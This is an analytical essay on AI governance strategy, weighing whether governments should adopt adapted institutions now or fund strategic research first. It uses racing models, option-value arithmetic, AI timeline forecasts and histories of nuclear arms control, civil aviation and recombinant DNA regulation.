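| Measure | Change in the model | New risk |
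|---|---|---|
| Trust-building | Enmity falls to 0.5 | 40% |
| Cheaper precautions | Each unit of safety costs half as much speed | 40% |
| Better security against theft | Lead grows to 0.5 | 50% |
| A safety minimum for the leader alone | Leader must keep *s* at 0.6 or more | About 70% |
| A safety minimum for both | Both must keep *s* at 0.6 or more | 10% |

The two rows about minimums illustrate a limit of national regulation. If only the leader must keep its safety at 0.6, the careless laggard drops to just under 0.3, overtakes it and wins, and the risk is as high as before. If the minimum binds both teams, the laggard can't go below 0.6, so the leader can keep its own safety at 0.9 without being overtaken.

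A minimum safety level for every developer is also the easiest of the five to defend when the dynamics are unclear. If every developer keeps its safety at 0.6 or above, the chance of disaster can't be more than 40 per cent, whoever wins and whatever they know about each other. This holds at any level of decisiveness, even when the loser's carelessness counts. But a minimum requires measuring safety and checking that every developer complies, and the verification methods examined earlier can't yet do either properly.

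Trust-building also passes this test, because lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in either *Racing to the Precipice* or the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. They point out, however, that enmity can be high either because two states are old rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would threaten even a state on good terms with the winner. Meetings and hotlines might help with old rivalries, but the threat from losing calls for something more like a believable promise that the winner will share the benefits and leave the loser secure.

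Better security helps in the two-team race, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* also includes cases where it doesn't, because a hostile laggard becomes reckless when kept behind. Better security may still be worth having for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

Discoveries that improve safety have more complicated effects. A discovery that lets developers run the same safety tests in half the time makes the race safer. But one that makes every model, careful or reckless, a tenth less likely to cause a disaster can make the race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40 per cent before the discovery, and it would fall to 36 per cent if nobody changed their behaviour. But the laggard is more willing to gamble because gambling is less dangerous, so the leader has to hurry to stay in front, and the risk rises to 46 per cent.

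*Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that rivals who are holding back from the riskiest technologies may respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, much as people drive faster on a road with better barriers. The size of this effect among AI developers is unknown and may vary with the kind of safety research.

R2 is therefore too strong if applied to every choice. A government can support a minimum standard that binds all the leading developers, and can try to lower enmity, without first settling the value of *m*. A minimum that members can raise later also fits the advice of Koremenos and colleagues on uncertainty. R2 is much more convincing for disclosure, technology sharing, export controls and data-centre security.

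People who want to govern AI with adapted institutional designs need more than these models provide. "Bind everyone to a minimum" is an aim, and choosing an institution to achieve it requires knowing whether Washington and Beijing would accept it, what would keep them in it, and who would detect a breach. The models leave out these questions because they take the players' options as given.

### Whether research could settle the question

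According to R3, research can uncover the strategic dynamics. In an online discussion of strategy research, one participant doubted that such research could ever show whether an intervention in AI governance does more good than harm. He thought the uncertainty existed because politics is chaotic, not because good concepts were lacking, and that removing it might require simulating huge numbers of societies.

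Another participant answered that everything looks chaotic until someone understands it. The planets seemed to wander arbitrarily before Kepler found his laws, they said, and the easiest way to build a simulation is to start with a good theory. The first participant replied that some things really are chaotic, and the two agreed that it was unclear how much of politics is chaotic.

Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but the solar system is chaotic over tens of millions of years, and no one can calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now. A system can be predictable for some purposes and not for others, so it helps to ask what is causing the doubt about each intervention.

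Some of the open questions are ordinary empirical ones, although companies hold some of the data. Whether disclosure helps depends on decisiveness and on the size of the lead, and researchers can learn something about both. Epoch AI already estimates how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Others could study whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival's release, or whether a small technical lead has turned into a lasting commercial one.

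In other cases, it is unclear which model applies, for instance whether governments want to win or would rather nobody built the system. Interviews, archives and past negotiations can help, but less reliably, because governments have reasons to misstate what they want and leaders change. The work on rational design is somewhat encouraging. Eight studies tested its conjectures on subjects from prisoners of war to air travel, and the editors concluded that the results generally supported the conjectures. However, the editors had recruited the contributors and asked them to work from the same framework, which is a reason to discount that conclusion somewhat.

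Some outcomes depend on accidents that no theory will predict, such as who wins a close election or whether an official believes a false report. Khrushchev's boast had its effect because the Air Force happened to misjudge the Soviet programme. With a good theory, analysts could have known that bluffing under secrecy is dangerous, but they could not have predicted the next intelligence estimate.

Research probably can't guarantee whether an intervention will help or harm in one particular race, as the doubter says, but R3 doesn't need a guarantee. A doctor prescribes a drug that helps most patients without knowing whether it will help this one. If research raised the probability that a disclosure rule would make the race safer from 50 to 70 per cent, and the possible harm was no larger than the possible benefit, a government would have a good reason to adopt the rule despite the remaining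 30 per cent chance that it wouldn't make the race safer.

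## Whether to act now or learn first

Premise A4 is that the people running an adapted institution can correct its mistakes as they go. Premise R4 is that research can finish in time and would cost less than a wrong design. Both premises concern timing, and economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, mostly about forests.

### What waiting can be worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, simplifies the problem to an owner's choice between keeping a forest and clearing it for farming. The owner knows what crops will earn but not what the forest will be worth.

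Suppose clearing the forest earns 60 in this decade and 60 in the next. Keeping it earns 20 in this decade. In the next, it earns 200 if scientists find a useful drug in its plants and nothing if they don't, with equal chances. Clearing it now is worth 120. Promising to keep it for both decades is also worth 120, which is 20 plus an average of 100. But an owner who keeps the forest for ten years and then decides gets 20 plus either 200 or, if the scientists find nothing, 60 from crops. That averages 150, and the extra 30 is the option value of waiting.

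The owner gains from waiting only because clearing is permanent and ten years of study will settle the question. The OECD points out that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Anyone who wants to postpone an AI institution on these grounds therefore needs both R3, the premise that research can uncover the strategic dynamics, and evidence that the institution would be hard to undo.

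Waiting can have permanent effects too. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming. Likewise, a government that postpones creating an AI institution avoids getting stuck with a bad one, but developers may release models that nobody can recall. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, says that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more in environmental policy than irreversible damage. That favours waiting, but Sims was re-examining the result for damage with a tipping point, which is closer to what many people fear from frontier AI.

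Estimates of option value vary a lot. Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that option value justified keeping more of Costa Rica's forest, but mattered much less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of a year later came to more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

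### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem in 1980 that affects both strategies. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". An early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's worst effect would be dust from unsealed roads. When smog and traffic deaths became obvious, cities had already grown up around the car.

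Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of experience and finds that the dilemma, a conflict between knowledge and control, is real but often manageable. Regulators cleaned up car exhausts even though millions of dirty cars were already on the road. They could catch up because they understood how the pollutants did harm and the damage built up gradually. Accidents in reactors and airliners were harder to predict, but the operators were few and technically competent, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

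The record is worse where a technology does harm in a new way, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a loosely defined set of abilities. All three are true of frontier AI. But frontier AI also has only a few developers, all technically competent, which is one of the things that made reactors manageable. It may therefore be easier to control now than later, even though we know little about it.

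Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions about other technologies. Such knowledge helps people who adapt existing institutional designs avoid mistakes that recur in many fields, such as putting investigators under the agency they are supposed to criticise. It helps them less with the responses of rival AI developers, which may have no close precedent.

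### A worked problem

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the choice depends on. A government can adopt a known design for overseeing frontier AI, and the design has an even chance of fitting (*p* = 0.5). It brings a benefit of 1 a year (*V*) if it fits and does harm of 0.5 a year (*L*) if it doesn't.

Researchers need three years (*T*) to find out whether the design fits. If they find it doesn't, the government can choose a replacement, which has a 60 per cent chance of fitting. Switching an institution that is already running costs *K*.

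Before anyone knows whether the design fits, it brings an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year. After the research, there is a 50% chance that the government keeps the known design, which brings 1 a year, and a 50% chance that it uses the replacement, which brings an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 a year. The overall average after the research is therefore 0.7 a year.

| Strategy over ten years | Calculation | Total |
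|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never revise | 10 × 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Research first, then adopt | 7 × 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Adopt now while researching, *K* = 1 | 3 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 1 | 5.15 |
| Adopt now while researching, *K* = 5 | 3 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 5 | 3.15 |

Researching first beats adopting a design and never looking at it again. But a government can also adopt now and do the research anyway. It then collects three years of early benefit, and half the time it has to pay for a switch. Since the later years are the same either way, acting while learning beats waiting when

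*T* × [*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > (1 − *p*)*K*

With these numbers, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is half of *K*, so acting now is better if *K* is below 1.5. This means the loss from switching must be smaller than the benefit of a year and a half under a good institution.

The part in square brackets is negative here if the design has less than a one-in-three chance of fitting. The design then does more harm than good while the government learns, so waiting is better even if switching is free. Wallsten can be less pessimistic than that and still favour waiting. If *K* is 5, waiting is better whenever the chance of a fit is below about 68 per cent.

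Adopting now becomes better than waiting when less than about four years and eight months remain, even if nobody can ever change the design. Over four years, for example, adopting without revision yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.7, because waiting leaves the government only one year to use what it learned.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the highest switching cost at which acting while learning still beats waiting.

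| Change to the ten-year problem | Highest *K* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| A design that doesn't fit is useless instead of harmful | 3 |
| The research has only a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer | 3 |
| Running the institution teaches people enough to finish the research a year early | 2.4 |
| Running the institution takes researchers away and delays the answer by a year | 0.6 |
| Benefits and harms in the first three years count half as much | 0.75 |

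The two rows about running the institution describe opposite effects on research. An institution that keeps good records would let researchers study the effects of its rules, which they can't measure until the rules exist. But it would also need staff who understand AI and international politics, some of whom would otherwise have done the research. If adopting an institution delays the answer by more than about twenty months, waiting is better even when switching costs nothing.

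The last row matters if AI becomes much more powerful in a few years. In that case, having the right institution later matters more than how well the first one performs. But in this problem, every harm is a yearly loss that stops when the government finds a better design. The harm from a catastrophe in the second year would continue after that, and a working institution might have prevented it.

The problem also assumes that a design either fits or doesn't. Most institutions fit in some respects, and their founders can replace one rule and keep the rest. *K* is often lower for partial changes than for a complete switch.

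### How hard a mistake is to undo

Nobody has measured *K* for an AI institution, but there is some evidence about what it depends on. Wallsten observes that new government bodies are politically fragile, but that those that last long enough become nearly impossible to reform or close. The American AI Safety Institute was given a new name and a very different mission within two years of its founding. Supporters of the original mission lost out, but the change shows that governments can sometimes alter a young institution without much trouble.

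If *K* starts near zero and grows as the institution ages, slow research affects the choice less than one might expect. Each extra year of research adds 0.25 to the early benefit of acting now, but it also increases the loss from switching later. In the worked problem, these two effects cancel when *K* grows by 0.5 a year. If *K* grows more slowly, acting while learning is better however long the research takes, provided there is still time to use the result.

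Statutes are harder to change than an agency's instructions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues for building governments' capacity to regulate AI before imposing much regulation, discusses California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken another bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

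Winter and Bullock say that this would have made the threshold more or less obsolete. That seems too strong, because the threshold would still have covered the most expensive American models. It would have missed some models it was meant to catch, which would have made the law less useful but not necessarily harmful. Their other example, a 1992 American law on home recording, became mostly irrelevant when people began copying music on personal computers. Acting early is easier to defend in cases like these, which resemble the row in the table where a misfit is merely useless.

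Wallsten fears premature rules, which companies would build their investments around. Such rules could have both a large *L* and a large *K*. The EU had to pass another law in 2026 just to postpone some duties in its AI Act. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for detailed technical rules than for a body that collects information.

### What industry gains while governments learn

Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, explains how waiting can have its own kind of lock-in. His argument, which Wallsten says "formalizes" the problem, is in words rather than equations:

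1. Policymakers learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it.
2. The more the industry grows, the more there is to learn from.
3. As it grows, the industry also gains money, employees and public support, and it turns these into political power.
4. When policymakers know what rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

The argument depends on how people learn. Governments could safely wait if researchers could find out everything in a laboratory while the industry stayed small. But the scholars at Wallsten's institution would study how companies and states behave, and the industry would keep growing while they did so.

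Callander also expects early companies to lobby for technical standards that favour their own methods. Later entrants would then copy those methods so that nobody can use the standards against them, and better approaches would go untried. Callander thus shows how having no rule could fix the direction of the technology, which is what Wallsten fears an early rule could do.

Suppose the worked problem also includes some chance that, after three years, the industry can block both any new institution and any change to an existing one. With *K* at 5, waiting was clearly better without this risk, but adopting now is better once the chance of being blocked passes about 41 per cent. With *K* at 1, adopting now is better whatever the chance.

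Callander offers limited evidence that the industry would become this strong. He points to cryptocurrency companies, which were the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. But a large industry isn't always powerful, because its influence also depends on whether voters like it and where its employees live. AI companies may also want different things from one another, and Callander hopes they will compete in politics as well as in the market.

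Callander suggests creating a new agency for AI early, or giving an existing agency responsibility for AI before companies can choose the one they like best. He asks what finance would look like if the United States had created its consumer finance agency before the industry's malpractice rather than after it. He also suggests separating the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts that have the most jobs. A government can take any of these steps without knowing the final rules. His argument is therefore a much better case for founding an institution early than for giving it a detailed rulebook. He acknowledges that the industry could capture the agency, but he thinks a new one devoted to AI would be less vulnerable.

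### How much time is left

Wallsten expects foundational research to take a decade or more, although his schedule includes a shared vocabulary, first evaluations and a classification of risks by the fourth or fifth year. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI becomes so capable that governments can no longer correct their mistakes. No forecast estimates that date directly. The nearest substitutes are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, and they differ by decades.

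Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050, if such AI arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires the AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

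These dates are about 2, 6 and 24 years from the end of 2026. The next table applies the same invented benefits to each period.

| Time left | Adopt now, never revise | Wait 3 years | Wait 5 years | Wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 years | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 24 years | 6 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 |

If Clark's date is right, research that takes three years is useless for this purpose. If the Metaculus date is right, three years of research would be worth waiting for, but five would not. If the institute's date is right, even ten years of research would be worth waiting for.

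If the three dates are equally likely, the better choice depends on how much a year of good oversight is worth in each period. If every year counts equally, waiting five years yields 4.7 on average and adopting without revision yields 2.7, because the longest period has so many years that benefit from a better design. But a year of good oversight is probably worth more if AI is about to become extremely powerful. If each year counts ten times as much in the two shorter periods, adopting yields 8.7 and waiting yields 6.8.

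Both ends of the range are open to doubt. Clark's company sells AI and benefits when people think AI is advancing quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government that is unsure between 2028 and 2050 has good reason not to let its only plan depend on one of those dates.

AI could also shorten the research. It can already help people search old treaties, classify thousands of enforcement decisions and explore the consequences of a formal model. But researchers would still have to persuade officials to talk, obtain companies' private records and wait to see how rivals respond to a new rule.

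Some early evidence comes from machine learning, where Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Strategic research would be harder to check, because often no experiment can show that an answer is wrong. Two cases are too few to show how much faster AI could make such work, and the systems are improving.

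Faster research wouldn't necessarily favour waiting, because the AI systems that speed it up could also speed up AI development. If research took half as long but only half as much time remained, acting while learning would be better than waiting only if the switching cost of correcting a bad design were no more than 0.75, down from 1.5. Finishing the research early also wouldn't make parliaments pass laws any faster.

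### The $12 million argument

The institution Wallsten proposes would cost $12 million a year. He weighs that against a possibly much larger loss if the world needs the research and doesn't have it, and concludes only that the investment is "a bet worth considering seriously".

This is a persuasive argument for funding research. Running the institution for ten years would cost about $120 million. If a lack of good analysis might lead to a loss of $100 billion, the institution would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that loss by just over 0.12 percentage points. In the worked problem, research is valuable even after a government has acted. Adding it to early adoption raises the total from 2.5 to 5.15 when *K* is 1, and from 2.5 to 3.15 when *K* is 5.

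The comparison still needs an estimate of how likely the research is to help. Without one, weighing a small cost against a large possible loss could justify almost any cheap project, including ones that would achieve nothing.

The argument doesn't support delaying other institutions, because the $12 million doesn't include the cost of delay. If a well-fitting institution were worth $1 billion a year, waiting three years in the worked problem would forgo $750 million of expected benefit, about twenty times the $36 million spent on research. Waiting would also avoid the cost of a possible switch, which might be even larger. That needs separate evidence, because the low price of research doesn't show how much a switch would cost.

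The export controls that Wallsten would keep as a stopgap don't strengthen the case for waiting either, because a government that adopts an institution now can keep them too.

### What the two strategies compete for

Governing AI now and building research capacity barely compete for money. Britain's £100 million for its AI testing institute would pay for Wallsten's institution for roughly ten years. Even a government with a tight budget could afford its fourteen scholars alongside a new regulator.

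Building institutions and building strategic research capacity compete for people. Wallsten calls the pool of talent thin, and a game theorist who understands AI could be useful to a university, a regulator or a company. How much this matters depends on the institution. An inspectorate mostly needs engineers, accountants and lawyers, so it would take few people from strategic research, but a team negotiating a treaty would want many of the same people. AI companies may draw away more researchers than either, since Wallsten's salary figures are below what industry pays. Dafoe, for example, left GovAI for Google DeepMind.

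Political attention is scarcer than money. A new regulator needs parliamentary time and a minister willing to use their influence to create it, while a private research institute needs neither. The two compete for attention mainly if politicians treat a research programme as a reason to put off a decision. That is more likely when the companies awaiting regulation pay for the research. American cigarette makers began funding research on smoking and health in 1954, and for years they argued that more research was needed.

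It is also unclear how long public attention lasts or how much effect it has. The forum post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* found that regulation increased fastest when journalists were most enthusiastic about AI. But its statistical tests could not show whether attention leads to laws or whether both rise as the technology improves. A legislator who believes this is a rare opportunity has reason to act, but this evidence can't confirm that belief.

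Acting now and learning first conflict most sharply over the chance to set the first rules. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* says governments want to write the standard that others copy, but warns that being first isn't always best. If an early design spreads and turns out to be wrong, many countries will have to change it at once. But if one government waits, others may still go ahead. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety policies, and Winter and Bullock note that these are much like the documents the companies were already producing voluntarily. In effect, the laws were modeled on the companies' policies before anyone had shown that those policies worked.

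## Whether theory or institutions came first in earlier technologies

Nuclear strategy is the best-known example of research coming before institutions, and it is Wallsten's main evidence for premise R3, that research can uncover strategic dynamics. He credits the vocabulary developed at and around RAND with making nuclear agreements possible, and writes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) "was built on this foundation".

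The order of events already makes the story less simple.

| Year | Strategic research | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, argues that armed forces now exist to avert wars | Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan |
| 1948 | RAND becomes an independent non-profit | |
| 1954 | Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND reports on the vulnerability of bomber bases | |
| 1957 | | The IAEA opens |
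| 1961 | Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin publish *Strategy and Arms Control* | |
| 1963 | | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | | NPT |
| 1972 | | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty |

### Five attempts to govern nuclear technology

In early 1946 five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a plan for international control of atomic energy in less than two months. They wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. They reasoned that inspectors alone couldn't stop countries from turning civilian plants into bomb factories, so they proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

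Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its own bombs until a late stage. The Soviet government wanted everyone to ban and destroy the weapons first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. Wallsten calls the plan naive, but a lack of theory doesn't seem to be why it failed. Acheson himself objected to Baruch's change on the veto because he expected it to guarantee a Soviet refusal.

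The IAEA began with a speech in December 1953, in which President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Diplomats from twelve countries drafted the statute, and about eighty governments approved it in 1956. The drafters kept the 1946 idea of an international atomic agency but dropped the plan for it to own mines and plants. They gave it a conference, a board and a secretariat, much like other bodies linked to the United Nations. Countries would accept inspections in return for help with reactors, a condition the United States already set when it supplied reactors to other countries.

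The agency never collected much nuclear material, and inspection gradually became its main job. So the founders adapted an older proposal but got the agency's purpose partly wrong, and their successors corrected it. The founders set up the agency four years before Schelling and Halperin's book, and they owed little to RAND.

The historian James Cameron gives a mostly political explanation for the next two agreements. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the test ban was largely about Germany. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and the West feared for Berlin. Banning atmospheric tests made it much harder for any new country to develop a weapon, and the talks linked the two fears through an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The treaty allowed underground tests because the two sides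 couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on those would need.

The NPT followed a similar course. Ireland proposed an agreement at the United Nations in 1958 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. The superpowers took it more seriously after China tested a bomb in October 1964. An American committee then warned that if countries such as India built nuclear weapons, Germany might too. According to Cameron, the main obstacle was West Germany's role in NATO's nuclear plans. In 1966 the Soviet Union accepted a German seat on a NATO consultative group, and the United States quietly abandoned a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet. Both also accepted wording vague enough to leave NATO's existing arrangements alone.

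The NPT's negotiators gave the job of checking compliance to the IAEA, which was already operating. This doesn't fit well with Wallsten's claim that the treaty rested on the strategists' vocabulary. Ideas about deterrence may have helped officials see why more nuclear states would be dangerous, but American leaders had a simpler reason to object, because a small country with a bomb could resist pressure from Washington.

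The ABM Treaty is a much better case for Wallsten. Schelling and Halperin had set out what *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes as the classical Cold War logic of arms control, that two enemies can both gain from limiting the weapons that would tempt either of them to strike first. A country with a good missile shield over its cities could attack first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would foresee this and build more missiles, so both countries may be safer if neither can defend itself.

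Few politicians would have come up with the argument against missile defences on their own. When President Johnson's government put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later, the Soviet government signed a treaty limiting each side to two defended sites.

Politics still determined the treaty's timing and what accompanied it. President Nixon wanted a missile defence system partly as a bargaining chip. In August 1969 the Senate approved the money by a single vote, during a wider revolt against military spending that the Vietnam War had provoked. Cameron argues that Nixon then hurried the arms talks because he had little progress to show in Vietnam or with China and needed a success.

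### How much the strategists mattered

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, makes the strongest case that experts shaped the ABM Treaty. He traces the idea of arms control from a group of American scientists and strategists to the American government, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the treaty. He calls the group an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognized experts who share a policy goal and beliefs about cause and effect. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to draw on, and Adler argues that the experts' models took its place.

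Adler credits the community with ten contributions. Some were intellectual, such as explaining why rivals should cooperate. The experts also made practical contributions by working out means of verification, suggesting reviews and conditions for withdrawal, preparing bargaining positions, and persuading members of Congress. Adler cites Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, as one example of how research changed minds. Wiesner was staff director of a 1957 study of civil defence, and wrote that its conclusions convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a nuclear war.

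People in the community disagreed about what caused wars. One faction blamed conflicts of interest, and the other blamed the weapons themselves. They could work together because they agreed on what to do next. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about the politicians who supported the ABM Treaty. They variously wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage, and the treaty offered something to each.

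The nuclear negotiators signed treaties even though they had not agreed on the purpose of arms control. This weakens Wallsten's argument that the AI summits achieved little because the countries had not agreed on the questions, let alone the answers.

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that the experts knew much that politicians didn't. According to a review in *Origins* of his book *Blind Oracles*, he found that RAND's work carried little weight with Eisenhower, who disliked abstract theory. Even the Air Force, which paid for RAND, generally ignored its suggestions unless they supported a request for more money. Eisenhower seems to have understood the main point without game theory, since he told an adviser that a nuclear war was impossible because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

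Adler and Kuklick disagree less than it seems. Kuklick's evidence of neglect is mostly from the 1950s, and Adler's main example is a treaty from 1972. RAND's ideas may well have had little influence for a decade and mattered later, when Kennedy brought strategists into government. They differ more on whether the ideas changed decisions or merely justified them. Nixon told Congress that the 1972 agreements would reduce fear on both sides, which was the arms controllers' argument, although in private he shared many of his critics' doubts.

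Adler's account also relies partly on people with an interest in the answer, including Schelling, whose influence he was trying to assess. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that negotiators had spent years arguing over the number of missiles while both countries made them faster and more accurate, which his theory warned against. Cameron thinks American governments wanted those improvements to reassure allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs.

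Strategic research seems to have contributed a lot to the ABM Treaty, a little to the test ban and the NPT, and almost nothing to the IAEA. Nobody can know whether the same concepts would have emerged without RAND, as Wallsten concedes. Brodie's work is some evidence that they would have, because he stated the central idea of deterrence two years before RAND became independent and five years before he joined it. Working out which forces could survive a surprise attack took much more labour, and a lone professor seems less likely to have done that.

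The research was also slow. The ABM Treaty came 24 years after RAND became independent, and in that time the American stockpile grew from about 50 weapons to a peak of about 31,000. Perhaps nothing could have prevented this. But a wait of the same length starting in 2026 would end in 2050, the latest of the three dates considered earlier for very capable AI.

### Vietnam

Strategists did their greatest harm after politicians began to listen to them. In Kuklick's account, Kennedy's advisers concluded from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that an opponent will back down under gradually increasing pressure, and they applied this lesson to Vietnam. From 1965 American aircraft bombed the North in gradually heavier raids, which were meant to make its leaders give in once the damage became too great. The leaders in Hanoi were willing to endure far more than the strategists had assumed.

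Wallsten considers Vietnam RAND's worst failure and, citing a history by Alex Abella, blames RAND's assumption that people behave rationally and predictably. This blames RAND a little too much. Kuklick mainly blames Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who treated the war as "an applied social science experiment", and Walt Rostow, who tried to fit a theory of economic modernisation to it. Neither came from RAND, though McNamara hired several people who did.

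RAND's research in Vietnam produced conflicting findings. In 1964 its researchers interviewed prisoners and defectors and described the communist guerrillas as disciplined and committed. A new project leader, Leon Gouré, then reported that bombing was breaking the guerrillas' morale, and officials in Washington much preferred his version. A respected research institute can therefore make a bad policy worse, because officials can choose the finding they like and cite the institute in support of it.

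This matters for Wallsten's design. RAND was legally independent from 1948, but most of its early money came from the Air Force, and Kuklick concludes that scholars there found it hard to criticise their benefactors. An endowed institute might find criticism easier, but RAND's successes would be weaker evidence that it would succeed, because RAND worked closely with a client that could share secrets and had to make decisions.

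Wallsten cites Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear weapons, which attributes their safety more to engineers who improvised and learned from near misses than to RAND's theoretical frameworks. This supports A4, the premise that people can correct an institution's mistakes while running it.

### Civil aviation

The governments that founded international aviation law had very little experience to go on. The first daily international passenger service, between London and Paris, began in August 1919. Seven weeks later, governments signed the Paris Convention.

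They borrowed much of it from shipping. An aircraft, like a ship, would have a nationality, registration marks, papers proving it was fit to travel, a licensed crew, and rules about lights and signals. The convention also set up a commission that could change most of the technical rules by a three-quarters vote, without a new treaty.

Scholars had studied who should control airspace for nearly twenty years before governments agreed on rules for it, and governments rejected their main conclusion. The French lawyer Paul Fauchille argued in 1901 that the air should be free, like the high seas, and an international association of lawyers agreed with him in 1906. Aircraft then bombed London and Paris during the First World War, and in 1919 governments gave each state complete control of its own airspace.

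The Paris system had flaws. A clause that restricted flights from non-member countries put off states that had been neutral in the war, so members softened it within a few years. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined, and in 1928 the United States agreed on a separate convention with Latin American countries.

In 1944 delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago and revised the rules for international aviation. They kept national control of airspace, registration and certificates of airworthiness. They also founded ICAO. Its council can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote, but a state can opt out of a standard if it tells the others. The delegates could not agree on economic rules, because the Americans wanted airlines to compete freely and the British wanted an international body to share out routes. They left most route rights to separate deals between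 pairs of countries, which still govern much of international flying.

Aviation is good evidence for adapting designs early. Its founders started with a borrowed pattern, used it for 25 years and replaced it with a better one. The system also worked for decades without one superpower, the Soviet Union, which didn't join ICAO until 1970. But nobody in 1919 thought that the first country to build a better airliner would dominate the world. Governments also had little reason to evade the safety rules, because cheating on pilot licences would mostly have endangered their own passengers. They argued hardest over routes, where one country's gain was another's loss, and never settled them collectively. Frontier AI involves more conflicts of this kind than aviation did.

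### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

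In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and required weakened bacteria for the more worrying experiments. They also banned a few kinds of experiment.

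Both the meeting and the guidelines came before any theory of the risk. The biologists took the idea of graded containment from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs and tumour viruses. They applied it to a hazard that nobody had measured, and chose strict rules because they didn't know how dangerous it was.

Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed little more than normal care.

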